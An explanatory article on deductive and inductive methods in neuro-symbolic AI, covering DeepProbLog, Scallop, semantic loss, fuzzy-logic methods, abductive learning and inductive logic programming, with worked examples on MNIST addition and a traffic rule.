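# Deductive and Inductive Methods in Neuro-Symbolic AI: Rules Given and Rules Learned

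## What do "deductive" and "inductive" mean in neuro-symbolic AI?

Neuro-symbolic AI uses neural networks and explicit rules together to produce answers. A neural network is a numerical function with many adjustable weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Neural networks are good at classifying photographs, sound and handwriting. A rule is a statement, such as "a car stops if an ambulance is close to it", written in a form that a program can apply. Usually the network turns an image into symbols (this object is an ambulance, these two objects are close together) and a reasoning program applies the rules to those symbols.

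In neuro-symbolic AI, "deductive" and "inductive" describe where a method's rules come from. A deductive method applies rules given to it by a person or some other outside source. An inductive method learns its rules, either from labelled examples or by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. The terms come from logic, where deduction derives what follows from given premises and induction goes from particular cases to a general statement, which may be wrong.

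The argument for combining networks with rules is that each is strong where the other is weak. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) describe networks as well suited to large amounts of noisy data, and symbolic systems as better at exact reasoning and at extrapolation, which means getting answers right outside the range of the training data. They report that critics of deep learning object that it is brittle, opaque, and needs too much data and energy. One of their examples is a network that has learned to add two handwritten digits. Once an engineer knows that the network computes a sum, it makes more sense to add the digits with ordinary arithmetic, which is exact and works for numbers of any size.

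*Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) observes that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of the field, although many systems carry the name. As a working test, Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a method as neurosymbolic only if it contains symbols with a defined meaning and operations on those symbols directly shape the training or the answer. A language model that writes a query for a reasoning engine to run or check passes this test, but a chatbot that only fetches a document does not.

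### A rule about ambulances

The vocabulary of logic is easiest to learn on a small case. This one comes from *LogiCity* (2024), in which Li and colleagues describe a simulated city whose traffic obeys logical rules:

`Stop(X) :- IsClose(X, Y), IsAmbulance(Y)`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so X stops if X is close to Y and Y is an ambulance. Stop, IsClose and IsAmbulance are predicates, which name properties or relations that are true or false of objects. X and Y are variables, or placeholders for objects. The conclusion on the left is the head of the rule, and the conditions on the right are its body. By convention, a variable in the head stands for any object, but a variable that appears only in the body needs just one object that fits. So every X must stop if at least one ambulance is close to it.

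Applying the rule to a particular car requires facts, which are statements about named objects with no conditions attached. Suppose the city contains a taxi t, an ambulance a and a pedestrian p, and the facts are IsAmbulance(a) and IsClose(t, a). Grounding the rule means replacing its variables with particular objects. Three choices for X and three for Y make nine ground rules. Only the one with t for X and a for Y has both its conditions among the facts, so the taxi stops.

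The facts and the rule together entail Stop(t), meaning that if they are all true, Stop(t) must be true too. They do not entail Stop(p). *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) explains the convention for such cases. The meaning of a simple logic program is the smallest set of ground facts that satisfies it, and everything outside that set counts as false. Here the set contains only the two original facts and Stop(t), so Stop(p) counts as false and the pedestrian does not have to stop. A reasoner applies rules exactly as written. If someone added the fact IsClose(a, a), the ambulance would have to stop for itself, because the rule does not require X and Y to be different.

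Background knowledge is the facts and rules a learner has before it starts. To get a system to discover the Stop rule, someone might give it the facts of a few hundred traffic scenes, and perhaps a rule that if A is close to B, then B is close to A.

In one of the simulator's tasks, a network has to identify the facts from a picture. For three objects and the two predicates in the body, that takes twelve judgements, three about which objects are ambulances and nine about which pairs are close. A property that a network identifies from raw input like this is called a concept. Some authors also call this step "grounding" because it ties a symbol to something in the world, but it is a different operation from replacing variables with objects.

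### MNIST addition, with the rule and without it

The field's standard test task, MNIST addition, is smaller still. MNIST is an old collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on each side, which even very small networks can learn to classify. MNIST addition makes this harder by hiding the digits' labels. The training data are pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their digits, so an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 come with the label 8. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18.

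*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) gives the version in which a person supplies the rule. DeepProbLog is a logic programming language in which neural networks can provide the probabilities of facts. The whole program for the task is one rule and one neural predicate:

`addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2`

Here X and Y are images, X2 and Y2 are the digits they show, and Z is the sum. In the original *DeepProbLog* paper (2018), the predicate digit stands for a neural network that assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. The rule supplies the addition, so the network only has to learn to recognise digits. Its evidence is rather indirect, because a label of 8 fits nine pairs of digits, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Only the labels 0 and 18 determine both digits.

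In the 2019 experiments, DeepProbLog, with the supplied rule, learned faster and ended up more accurate than an ordinary network trained to sort pairs of images directly into the 19 sums. According to the paper, this is because the ordinary network has to handle 100 combinations of digits, whereas the network inside DeepProbLog only has to distinguish ten digits.

Without the rule, the system still has the images and the sums, but it has to work out how the digits combine. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) describes a system named NSIL, whose designers limit it to addition, subtraction and multiplication. Even before the network can recognise a digit, the labels favour addition, because subtracting one digit from another never gives more than 9 and no two digits multiply to 11, 13 or 17. Marra and colleagues discuss a variant with three images, in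 which the third shows the result and the operation is unknown. If the network reads 3, 5 and 8, addition fits. If it reads 3, 5 and 7, none of the three operations fits, and the network has probably misread a digit.

Without the rule, mistakes about digits and mistakes about the rule can mask each other. Rader and Russo call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the network has no digit labels to train on without a rule to produce them, and the rule learner has no digits to work with until the network is trained.

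### Who supplies the rules?

*LogiCity* also contains the definitions that give the two families their names. Li and colleagues call a method deductive if it assumes that the rules are already known or that an oracle, an outside source whose output the system accepts as given, can generate them. Some deductive methods penalize the network during training whenever its outputs break the rules. Others, such as DeepProbLog, build a reasoner that can pass a learning signal back through the rules to the network. Inductive methods have to generate the rules. Some, such as Popper, search explicitly through candidate rules. Others, such as Neural Logic Machines, are networks with a logic-inspired design whose "rules" exist only in the weights. Calling these rules is a stretch, since a person cannot simply read them. Marra and colleagues describe this loss of inspectability as a trade-off of learning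 structure implicitly.

Li and colleagues identify drawbacks in both kinds of method. Deductive methods depend on laborious manual engineering, which limits them in areas where nobody has formalised the knowledge. Inductive methods must search a space of possible rules that can grow exponentially, and researchers have tested them mostly in very simple environments.

Because the definition in *LogiCity* mentions an oracle, Li and colleagues class a system as deductive even when a large language model, rather than a person, writes the program it runs. Rader and Russo instead class language models that write logic programs under rule learning. Their choice suits someone who wants to know how much a person has to write, but the choice in *LogiCity* is better for understanding failure. A rule that a language model wrote and no data tested can be wrong in the same way as one a person wrote carelessly,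 and the reasoner will apply it just as strictly. A workable test is to count a rule as learned if labelled examples or rewards could have ruled it out, and as given otherwise.

### Learning numbers or learning rules

Marra and colleagues divide the field by what the learner has to adjust. In parameter learning, the rules stay fixed and the learner finds only the numbers that go with them. For example, if drivers usually give way to ambulances, it might find that the Stop rule holds with probability 0.9. In a neuro-symbolic system, these numbers include the network's weights, so training a digit classifier through a supplied addition rule is also parameter learning. In structure learning, the learner starts from an empty model and has to find both the rules and their probabilities.

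Structure learning is much harder than parameter learning. Parameter learning is a form of curve fitting, and standard methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step, can do it. Structure learning is a search through combinations. Marra and colleagues describe it as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. With ten predicates to choose from, there are 1,000 ways to fill a rule body of three conditions, before counting the ways to arrange the variables. However, a learner that only tunes numbers depends on its user for the rules, and will produce a poor model if those rules are poor.

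Parameter learning mostly goes with deductive methods and structure learning with inductive ones, but there are exceptions. In ∂ILP, a system for learning rules by gradient descent, the user writes templates, a program generates many candidate rules from them, and training adjusts a weight on each candidate. This is technically parameter learning, but it selects rules that nobody chose beforehand, and Li and colleagues list ∂ILP as inductive. Conversely, Li and colleagues class DeepProbLog as deductive, while Marra and colleagues credit it with learning both parameters and structure, since its user can leave holes in a program for a network to fill. *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (2025) is more inductive. It starts from the premise that in many practical settings nobody can supply the logical structure in advance, and its method builds a tree of logical tests from scratch while training the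 networks inside those tests.

### Four combinations of concepts and rules

Rader and Russo classify neuro-symbolic systems by where the rules come from and by how the network learns its concepts. The network may learn them before any rules are involved, or it may have to learn them from the final answers. Their survey covers only systems that use answer set programming (ASP), a logic language whose solver returns every consistent solution of a set of rules, but the classification also works for other languages.

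| | Rules given (deductive) | Rules learned (inductive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Concepts given**: training on labelled concepts comes first | ASP-VQA answers questions about pictures of objects | FFNSL finds the rules that decide a card game |
| **Concepts learned**: only the final answers have labels | NeurASP learns digits from their sums | NSIL learns digits and also finds the addition rule |

ASP-VQA combines a pre-trained object detector with hand-written rules to answer questions such as how many blue objects a scene contains. Nothing is learned after the two are combined, and the difficulty lies in translating the detector's output into symbols. To make this easier, ASP-VQA passes on several likely categories for an object, so the reasoner can choose another if the top guess makes no sense. NeurASP is given the rule for MNIST addition, and the difficulty is getting the learning signal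 from the sum back through the rules to the network. FFNSL starts with a network that already recognises playing cards and looks for rules that explain who wins, even though the network sometimes misreads a card. NSIL faces all of these difficulties together.

The right-hand column needs a qualification, because a person still decides which rules the system may consider, as with NSIL's three operations. Researchers call such restrictions a language bias. Marra and colleagues point out that an overly strict bias excludes the correct rule, while an overly loose one makes the search unmanageable. A loose bias and a nearly finished program with one part left to learn both fall somewhere between rules given and rules learned.

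A taxonomy by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb discuss, sorts neuro-symbolic systems into six types by how their neural and symbolic parts connect. DeepProbLog belongs to Type 3, in which a neural network does one task and exchanges inputs and outputs with a symbolic system that does another. A system that had to learn the addition rule itself could also be Type 3, so a system's type does not show whether it is deductive or inductive.

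### Inductive systems also deduce

An inductive system also needs deduction to test its candidate rules. Suppose a learner is considering the rule that X stops whenever X is close to any Y. In one training scene, a car passes close to a pedestrian and drives on. The rule and the facts of that scene together entail that the car stops, which is false. The learner has to draw that conclusion to discover that the rule is too broad and needs a further condition, such as IsAmbulance(Y).

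ProbFoil, a rule learner that Marra and colleagues use as an illustration, works this way on family relations. It starts with four pairs of grandparent and grandchild, and a list of who is whose mother or father. Its first rule is the broadest one, that everybody is everybody's grandparent, and it adds conditions one at a time. After each addition, it uses deduction to count the true and false examples the rule covers. No rule with a single condition covers any of the four pairs. The rule "X is the mother of Y and Y is the mother of Z" covers two, Jacqueline with each of her two grandchildren, and no false ones. ProbFoil keeps this rule and starts again on the grandfather's two examples.

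Induction draws conclusions that go beyond the evidence. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb observe that a learner would in theory need to see every instance to be sure of a statement about all objects. In practice, it has to generalize from the instances it has seen and be ready to revise its conclusion. If every ambulance in the training scenes had a police car beside it, a rule about police cars would fit the examples as well as a rule about ambulances. Correct deduction from the wrong rule would not expose the mistake until a scene contained one vehicle without the other.

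A second confusion arises because some authors call all neural learning inductive, since networks generalise from data, and all symbolic reasoning deductive. Nearly every neuro-symbolic system is then both, so the words no longer distinguish NeurASP from NSIL. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) makes finer distinctions, giving the neural and symbolic modules each a function for deduction, induction and abduction. Abduction is reasoning back from an outcome to facts that would explain it, for instance from the sum 8 to the pairs of digits that could have produced it. In this scheme, running the network on an image is part of deduction, training the network is neural induction, and adding new rules is symbolic induction. Only adding rules would make a method inductive in the sense of Li and colleagues. A paper that classes the training of DeepProbLog's network as induction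 therefore need not disagree with one that calls DeepProbLog deductive, because the label "deductive" refers to the addition rule, which a person wrote.

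## How does a system learn when it is given the rules?

When a system is given the rule for MNIST addition, it has to use errors in the sum to adjust the network's weights. Gradient descent does this by calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. An ordinary logic program provides no useful gradient because its answer is either true or false, so a small change in a weight usually leaves the answer unchanged and occasionally flips it.

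A differentiable logic engine avoids this problem by calculating with probabilities. The network passes on a probability for every digit instead of its best guess, and the engine computes the probability of each sum, which rises and falls smoothly with the network's outputs. DeepProbLog does this calculation exactly. Other methods leave out or replace part of it, usually to save time.

### From network outputs to the probability of an answer

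DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can carry probabilities. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* explains ProbLog with the example of a house alarm. A burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake has probability 0.2, and Mary is able to hear the alarm with probability 0.5. The alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. Mary calls if the alarm goes off and she hears it.

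ProbLog treats the three uncertain facts as independent, and each combination of their truth values is a possible world. The world with a burglary, no earthquake and Mary able to hear has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. Nothing is uncertain within a world, so the rules apply in the ordinary way. They entail that Mary calls in three of the eight worlds, which have probabilities 0.04 (burglary only), 0.09 (earthquake only) and 0.01 (both). The probability that Mary calls is their total, 0.14. This calculation is known as weighted model counting, because logicians call a world that makes a formula true a model of the formula.

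DeepProbLog adds one construct, the neural predicate. For MNIST addition the programmer writes:

`nn(m_digit, [X], Y, [0, ..., 9]) :: digit(X, Y)`

This line names the digit network, m_digit, its input X, and the possible values of its output Y. DeepProbLog treats the ten values as alternatives, exactly one of which is true. Once the network has processed an image, its outputs are probabilities attached to facts, like the 0.1 attached to the burglary, and ProbLog can reason with them as usual. The network can have any architecture as long as its outputs form a probability distribution.

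### Why overlapping proofs cannot simply be added

Listing every world soon becomes impractical because each additional uncertain fact doubles the number of worlds. It is more efficient to start from proofs, which are sets of facts that are enough to derive the answer. There are two proofs that Mary calls. A burglary and Mary hearing the alarm have a joint probability of 0.05, and an earthquake and Mary hearing the alarm have a joint probability of 0.10. Their sum, 0.15, is too high because it counts twice the world in which all three facts are true.

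The problem is clearer in the formula "a or b". If a has probability 0.6 and b has 0.7, adding them gives 1.3, which cannot be a probability. Rewriting the formula as "a, or else b without a" fixes this. The meaning is the same, but the two parts can never both be true, so their probabilities can be added to give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

ProbLog does this rewriting automatically for much larger formulas, in a step called knowledge compilation. As Marra and colleagues explain, the compiled formula has two properties. Parts joined by "or" are mutually exclusive, and parts joined by "and" have no facts in common. The engine can then replace every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication, which turns the formula into an arithmetic circuit. To answer a question, DeepProbLog proceeds as follows:

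1. It starts from the query, such as "these two images add up to 3", works backwards through the rules, and keeps only the ground rules that could help to prove it. For a sum of 3, the digits from 4 to 9 drop out.
2. It runs the network on the images and attaches the resulting probabilities to the digit facts.
3. It rewrites the ground rules as a single formula over the uncertain facts.
4. It compiles the formula into a circuit.
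5. It evaluates the circuit from the inputs up to the final probability.

Compilation can be slow and the circuit can grow very large, which is the main limit on the problems that DeepProbLog can handle.

### One training step, worked through

Suppose that only the digits 0 to 3 exist, and that a pair of images, A and B, has the label 3. For the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the network gives image A the probabilities (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and image B the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1). Four pairs of digits add up to 3. They are mutually exclusive, since an image shows only one digit, so here the engine can simply add their probabilities:

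P(sum = 3) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

Training is meant to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.46 = 0.78. The loss would be 0 if the network were certain of a correct pair.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's outputs. Raising the probability of "A is 1" raises P by 0.6 times as much, because that probability is multiplied by the probability of "B is 2", which is 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by P, and adding a minus sign because the loss falls as P rises, gives −0.6 / 0.46 = −1.30. The other gradients are calculated the same way.

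| A, B | Probability of the pair | Gradient for A's digit | Gradient for B's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 1, 2 | 0.42 | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| 2, 1 | 0.02 | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| 3, 0 | 0.01 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

A negative gradient means that raising the output would lower the loss. Among A's outputs the gradient is most negative for "A is 1", and among B's for "B is 2". All the gradients are negative because each of the four digits could be part of a correct pair. But the network cannot raise all its outputs at once, because they come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For each digit, the gradient on the raw score is the probability the network gave minus the probability once the label is known. The network gave "A is 1" a probability of 0.70, which rises to 0.42 / 0.46 = 0.91 given that the sum is 3. The gradient is therefore −0.21,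 so training raises the score for 1 and slightly lowers the scores for 0, 2 and 3. In effect, the rule and the label together produce a corrected set of probabilities that the network is trained to match.

To do this automatically, DeepProbLog carries a pair of numbers through the circuit, a probability and its derivatives, and combines them with the sum and product rules of calculus. The chain rule links the result to the weights:

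dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σᵢ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ)

Here L is the loss, θ is any weight in the network, and pᵢ is the network's i-th output. The circuit supplies dP/dpᵢ, and standard neural network training software supplies dpᵢ/dθ. Neither calculation depends on how the other is done. In MNIST addition, the same network classifies both images, so the contributions to the gradient from A and B are added.

The same arithmetic shows which examples matter at the start. An untrained network might give all four digits a probability of 0.25. A label of 3 leaves every digit at 0.25, since any digit could be one of the pair, and the gradient on the scores is zero. A label of 0 fits only one pair and raises the probability of 0 in both images to 1. Learning therefore must begin with the extreme sums, and the middle ones become informative once the network has started to tell some digits apart.

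Examples in which a fact hardly affects the outcome teach the network little about that fact. In a game from *DeepProbLog*, a player flips two coins and draws a red or blue ball, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The network has to learn to recognise heads and tails from images labelled only with the game's result. Suppose it gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and the probability of a red ball is 0.5. The circuit correctly computes the probability of winning as 0.96, whereas adding the three probabilities would give 1.6. The probability of winning changes at a rate of 0.4 with the first coin's probability of heads and only 0.05 with the second's, because the second coin decides the game only when the first shows tails and the ball is blue. A loss teaches the network much more about the second coin than a win does, because the player loses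 only when both coins show tails and the ball is blue.

### What the supplied rule buys

In the 2019 experiments on MNIST addition, having the rule helped more when there was less training data. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog reached 97.2% accuracy and an ordinary network 93.5%. With 3,000 pairs the figures were 92.2% and 78.3%, and with 300 they were 67.2% and 23.6%. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, so a small dataset does not reliably produce a good digit classifier even when the rule is correct.

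The rule also remains in use after training, so a programmer can change it. DeepProbLog's developers, Manhaeve and colleagues, put the digit network trained on single-digit sums into a program that adds two-digit numbers. Without further training it reached 93.4% accuracy, against 95.2% for a system trained on 15,000 two-digit sums. The ordinary network reached 60.9% with the same 15,000 examples and 1.3% with 1,500. Marra and colleagues make the general point that a programmer can extend or change rules without retraining when they form part of the calculation, whereas rules that only influenced training are held only implicitly in the network's weights.

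### Keeping only the most likely proofs

Scallop is a language with the same purpose as DeepProbLog, but it lets the user choose how exact the reasoning should be. *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an option called top-k proofs. Scallop attaches a set of proofs to every fact it derives. Each time it combines facts, it keeps only the k most probable of the resulting proofs. It then does weighted model counting on these, which is a much smaller task than using every proof.

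In the example above, k = 1 keeps only the pair 1 and 2. The estimated probability of the sum drops from 0.46 to 0.42, and the gradient goes entirely to "A is 1" and "B is 2". For this task, training with k = 1 amounts to labelling the images with whichever pair the network rates most likely among those with the correct sum. If the images actually show a 2 and a 1, that step trains the network entirely toward the wrong pair, whereas exact reasoning would leave some weight on the true one.

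This did little harm in practice. Scallop reached 97.46% on MNIST addition with k = 1, and its developers got no improvement from k = 3, 5 or 10. They suggest that network training tolerates some noise in its signal. But MNIST addition is an easy test, since the correct pair soon stands out. The developers recommend starting with k = 3 for new tasks.

Scallop also offers two options that need less computation and keep no proofs. One replaces "and" with the minimum and "or" with the maximum. In the example it gives 0.6, the smaller of the two probabilities in the best pair, and passes a gradient only to "B is 2". The other multiplies for "and", adds for "or" and caps the result at 1. That is exact for MNIST addition, but for the coin game it would reduce 1.6 to 1, a certain win. Neither option can detect contradictions. If an object is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1,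 and cannot be both, a rule that requires both colours should get probability 0. The minimum gives 0.1 and the product 0.09. When Scallop keeps the proofs, it can detect that red and green exclude each other and remove the contradictory proof.

### Rules as a penalty

In DeepProbLog and Scallop, the rules compute the answer from the network's outputs. Deductive methods that penalise broken rules use the rules only during training. Semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced, is the closest to DeepProbLog. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule:

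semantic loss = −log Σ (probability of each assignment that satisfies the rule)

The network gives the probabilities, one for each yes-or-no output, and the formula treats the outputs as independent. The sum is again a weighted model count. Training minimises the ordinary loss on labelled examples plus a multiple of the semantic loss.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rule that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Suppose that a network gives "green" 0.9, "clear" 0.9 and "forward" 0.3. The one forbidden combination, green and clear but not forward, has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567, which leaves 0.433 for the permitted ones. The semantic loss is −ln 0.433 = 0.84. Training on this loss raises "forward", but it also lowers "green" and "clear", because the rule also holds when the light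 is red or the road is blocked. A penalty for breaking a rule does not show which output was wrong, and only labelled examples can show that.

Semantic loss needs no labels, so a network can use it to learn from unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues tested this with the rule that every image belongs to exactly one class. The rule doesn't specify which class is right, but a network that spreads its probability across several classes has a high loss, so training pushes it towards a single class. With 100 labelled digits and the rest of the MNIST training images unlabelled, a standard network reached 78.5% accuracy, and the same network with semantic loss reached 98.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. Part of the improvement has little to do with logic, since a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, with no logical formula,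 reached 96.3% on the digits. But Xu and colleagues know of no straightforward way to extend that penalty to complicated rules, such as the rule that a set of roads must form a connected path, whereas semantic loss covers them without modification.

The drawback is that nothing enforces the rule after training, so the network may still give an answer that the rule forbids. Marra and colleagues describe this as trading control for scale, since a network runs faster without a logic engine attached.

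DomiKnowS, a Python framework, can apply rules during both training and prediction. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) describes one DomiKnowS training method that gives each rule a multiplier, which sets the strength of the penalty for breaking it. Training adjusts the multipliers along with the network's weights, so nobody has to fix the strength in advance. At prediction time, an optimisation program can search for the assignment that best fits the network's outputs while obeying the rules. DomiKnowS can also apply a separate loss to each concept. In MNIST addition, for example, if a few of the digits had labels, the network could learn from those directly as well as from the sums.

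### Rules as a guarantee

A semantic probabilistic layer builds the rule into the last layer of the network, where it can never be broken. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability the network would give an output without the rule, and c is 1 if the output satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Z is the total of q × c over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. In the traffic example, the forbidden combination was the most likely without the layer, with a probability of 0.567, and the layer reduces this to 0. The layer divides the other probabilities by 0.433, so green, clear and forward rises from 0.243 to 0.56 and becomes the prediction.

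The layer multiplies two circuits, one for q and one for the rule, and both must meet structural conditions that make Z quick to compute. Because q is a circuit, it can represent correlations between labels, which separate yes-or-no outputs cannot. Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on tasks such as finding the lowest-weight path across a map from the video game Warcraft. On that task, networks trained with semantic loss still produced broken paths, while the layer produced none and was more accurate.

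A consistent output can still be inaccurate, as when a path is connected but far from optimal. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that if the layer's rule wrongly excludes a valid output, the system can never predict it, whatever the training data contain. With semantic loss, the same mistake only biases the system, and enough labelled examples might outweigh that bias. The layer therefore suits rules without exceptions, such as "every cat is an animal", better than rules of thumb like the one about green lights.

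Other layers give similar guarantees for fewer kinds of rule. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) notes that one of them, MultiplexNet, requires the rule to be written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", which is far too long for many tasks. Researchers are still looking for a layer that offers the guarantee at scale. *Casper* (2026) aims to provide one that needs no engineering for each new problem beyond writing down the constraints.

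### Degrees of truth instead of probabilities

Fuzzy logic avoids weighted model counting altogether. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the truth of a compound statement directly from the truth of its parts. There are several ways to do this, and the user has to choose one. Marra and colleagues list three standard sets of formulas:

| | Product | Łukasiewicz | Gödel |
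|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a × b | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) |
| a or b | a + b − a × b | min(1, a + b) | max(a, b) |
| if a then b, when a is greater than b | b / a | 1 − a + b | b |

If a is no greater than b, "if a then b" is completely true in all three. When every statement is either completely true or completely false, all three give the same results as ordinary logic.

Semantic-based regularization turns a fuzzy rule into a penalty. Suppose the rule is that people under stress smoke, and one network gives "Mary is stressed" 0.9 while another gives "Mary smokes" 0.4. Under the Łukasiewicz formulas, the rule is true to degree min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.5, and the penalty is one minus that, also 0.5. Marra and colleagues give the truth degree itself as the loss, which must be a slip, because a system that minimised it would learn to break the rule. Their three-class example of semantic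 loss has the same problem because it omits the negative logarithm.

Logic Tensor Networks apply the idea to full first-order logic, which includes "for all" and "there exists". In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), every object is an array of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and every predicate is a function, often a neural network, that maps objects to a degree of truth. A statement about all objects needs some way to combine many degrees into one. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), whose examples include loan applications, gives the usual formula:

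truth of "for all" = 1 − (average of (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the truth of the statement for object i, and p sets the strictness. If a rule is completely true for two objects and true to degree 0.4 for a third, p = 1 gives the plain average, 0.8, and p = 2 gives 0.65. As p grows, the result approaches 0.4, the lowest of the three values. A low p therefore tolerates exceptions, which may be sensible for rough rules, but "for all" then no longer has its ordinary meaning. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes learning in a Logic Tensor Network as optimisation under first-order constraints relaxed by a loss function.

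Fuzzy logic is attractive because it keeps the loss relatively small. Marra and colleagues note that a fuzzy loss grows in proportion to the number of ground rules, whereas the compiled formula behind semantic loss can be exponentially larger. But fuzzy logic does not preserve the meaning of the rules. In the Łukasiewicz column, if a is true to degree 0.5, then "a or a" is true to degree 1, although the two are logically equivalent. Two people who write the same rule differently can therefore end up training different systems. Xu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with semantic loss, which depends only on what a formula means.

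The choice of formulas also affects whether the system learns at all. Suppose a new network for MNIST addition gives each of the ten digits a truth of 0.1. The Łukasiewicz "and" then gives any two digits max(0, 0.1 + 0.1 − 1) = 0. Small changes in the network leave the result at 0, so the gradient is zero and the network does not learn. The product formulas avoid this problem, and *NeuPSL* reports that the developers of Logic Tensor Networks suggest them. They are still not exact. In the four-digit example, they give the sum a truth of 0.44 instead of 0.46, because the product "or" subtracts for overlaps between pairs of digits, although two different pairs cannot both occur.

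### Correcting the labels instead

Abductive learning passes no gradient through the rules. *DeepProbLog* describes the method of Dai and colleagues as combining ordinary logical rules with the network's best guesses. If the guesses contradict the rules, the method replaces some of the guesses with unknowns until the rules can be satisfied. The reasoner then finds values for the unknowns, which can serve as training labels.

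For instance, a network might read two images as 9 and 1 when their correct sum is 3. The 9 must be wrong, since no digit added to 9 gives 3. If the reasoner keeps the 1, the other digit must be 2, so the first image gets the label 2 and the network trains on it as it would on any labelled digit. If the network had read 1 and 1, the reasoner could change either of them to 2, and the sum alone would not determine which change was correct.

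The reasoner can be any program that finds consistent answers, because it does not have to be differentiable. But, much as with Scallop at k = 1, the system trains on one explanation per example as if it were certain, whereas DeepProbLog spreads the training signal over all the explanations according to their probability. If the network's guesses are poor at first, many of the corrected labels will be wrong too.

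### What these systems learn and what they cannot

All of these methods can learn concepts, such as what a 3 looks like, from labels on something else, such as the sum of two digits. Even with correct labels, though, a network can learn the wrong digits and still satisfy the rules. Some of the systems can also learn numbers inside the rules, such as probabilities. In one DeepProbLog experiment on MNIST addition, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a fraction of the sum labels with random ones and added a fact to the program stating that an example is noisy, with a probability to be learned. When 20% of the labels were random, the system estimated 21.2%, and when 80% were, it estimated 80.3%. With 80% random labels, it still recognised 73.2% of the sums in a clean test set, compared with 46.4% for DeepProbLog without the noise fact and 8.8% for the ordinary network.

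DeepProbLog can also learn the distribution of something that the images never show. In a simplified poker game, it received pictures of the players' cards and the probability of each result, but no pictures of the card the players shared. To make training more reliable, the developers revealed the shared card in a tenth of the examples. Six of ten runs succeeded, and in those DeepProbLog estimated the frequencies of jacks, queens, kings and aces among the shared cards to within half a percentage point.

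A programmer can also write a program but leave some of its decisions for a neural network to learn. For sorting, Manhaeve and colleagues wrote out bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, and left a network to learn only when to swap them. After training on lists of up to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. For arithmetic word problems, the program listed the possible operations and networks chose among them based on the text, with up to 96.5% accuracy. In both cases the programmer supplied the structure, and what the networks learned is stored as weights rather than as rules a person could read.

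None of these methods can find a rule that nobody wrote down. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) classes Logic Tensor Networks as a form of abduction because they fill in the truth of facts under given formulas and do not find new ones. In the noise experiment, when every label was random, DeepProbLog estimated the share of noise at 98.5%, in effect ignoring the addition rule. If the labels were differences between digits, a system like it could do the same, or it could learn to misread the digits so that their sums matched more of the labels. It could not change addition to subtraction, because no weight in the program corresponds to that choice. A programmer could write in both operations and let the system learn a probability for each, but would have to think of subtraction first.

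## How can a system find rules by search?

A system can find a rule by proposing one, checking it against the examples, and changing it if it fails. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, works this way. Most ILP systems contain no neural network and start from facts that are already in symbolic form. Neuro-symbolic systems can run the same search on facts that a network has extracted from an image.

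An ILP task has three inputs: background knowledge B, a set of positive examples E⁺ and a set of negative examples E⁻. The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The sign ∪ combines two sets, and ⊨ means "entails". The background knowledge and the hypothesis together must entail every positive example, which makes the hypothesis complete, and no negative example, which makes it consistent.

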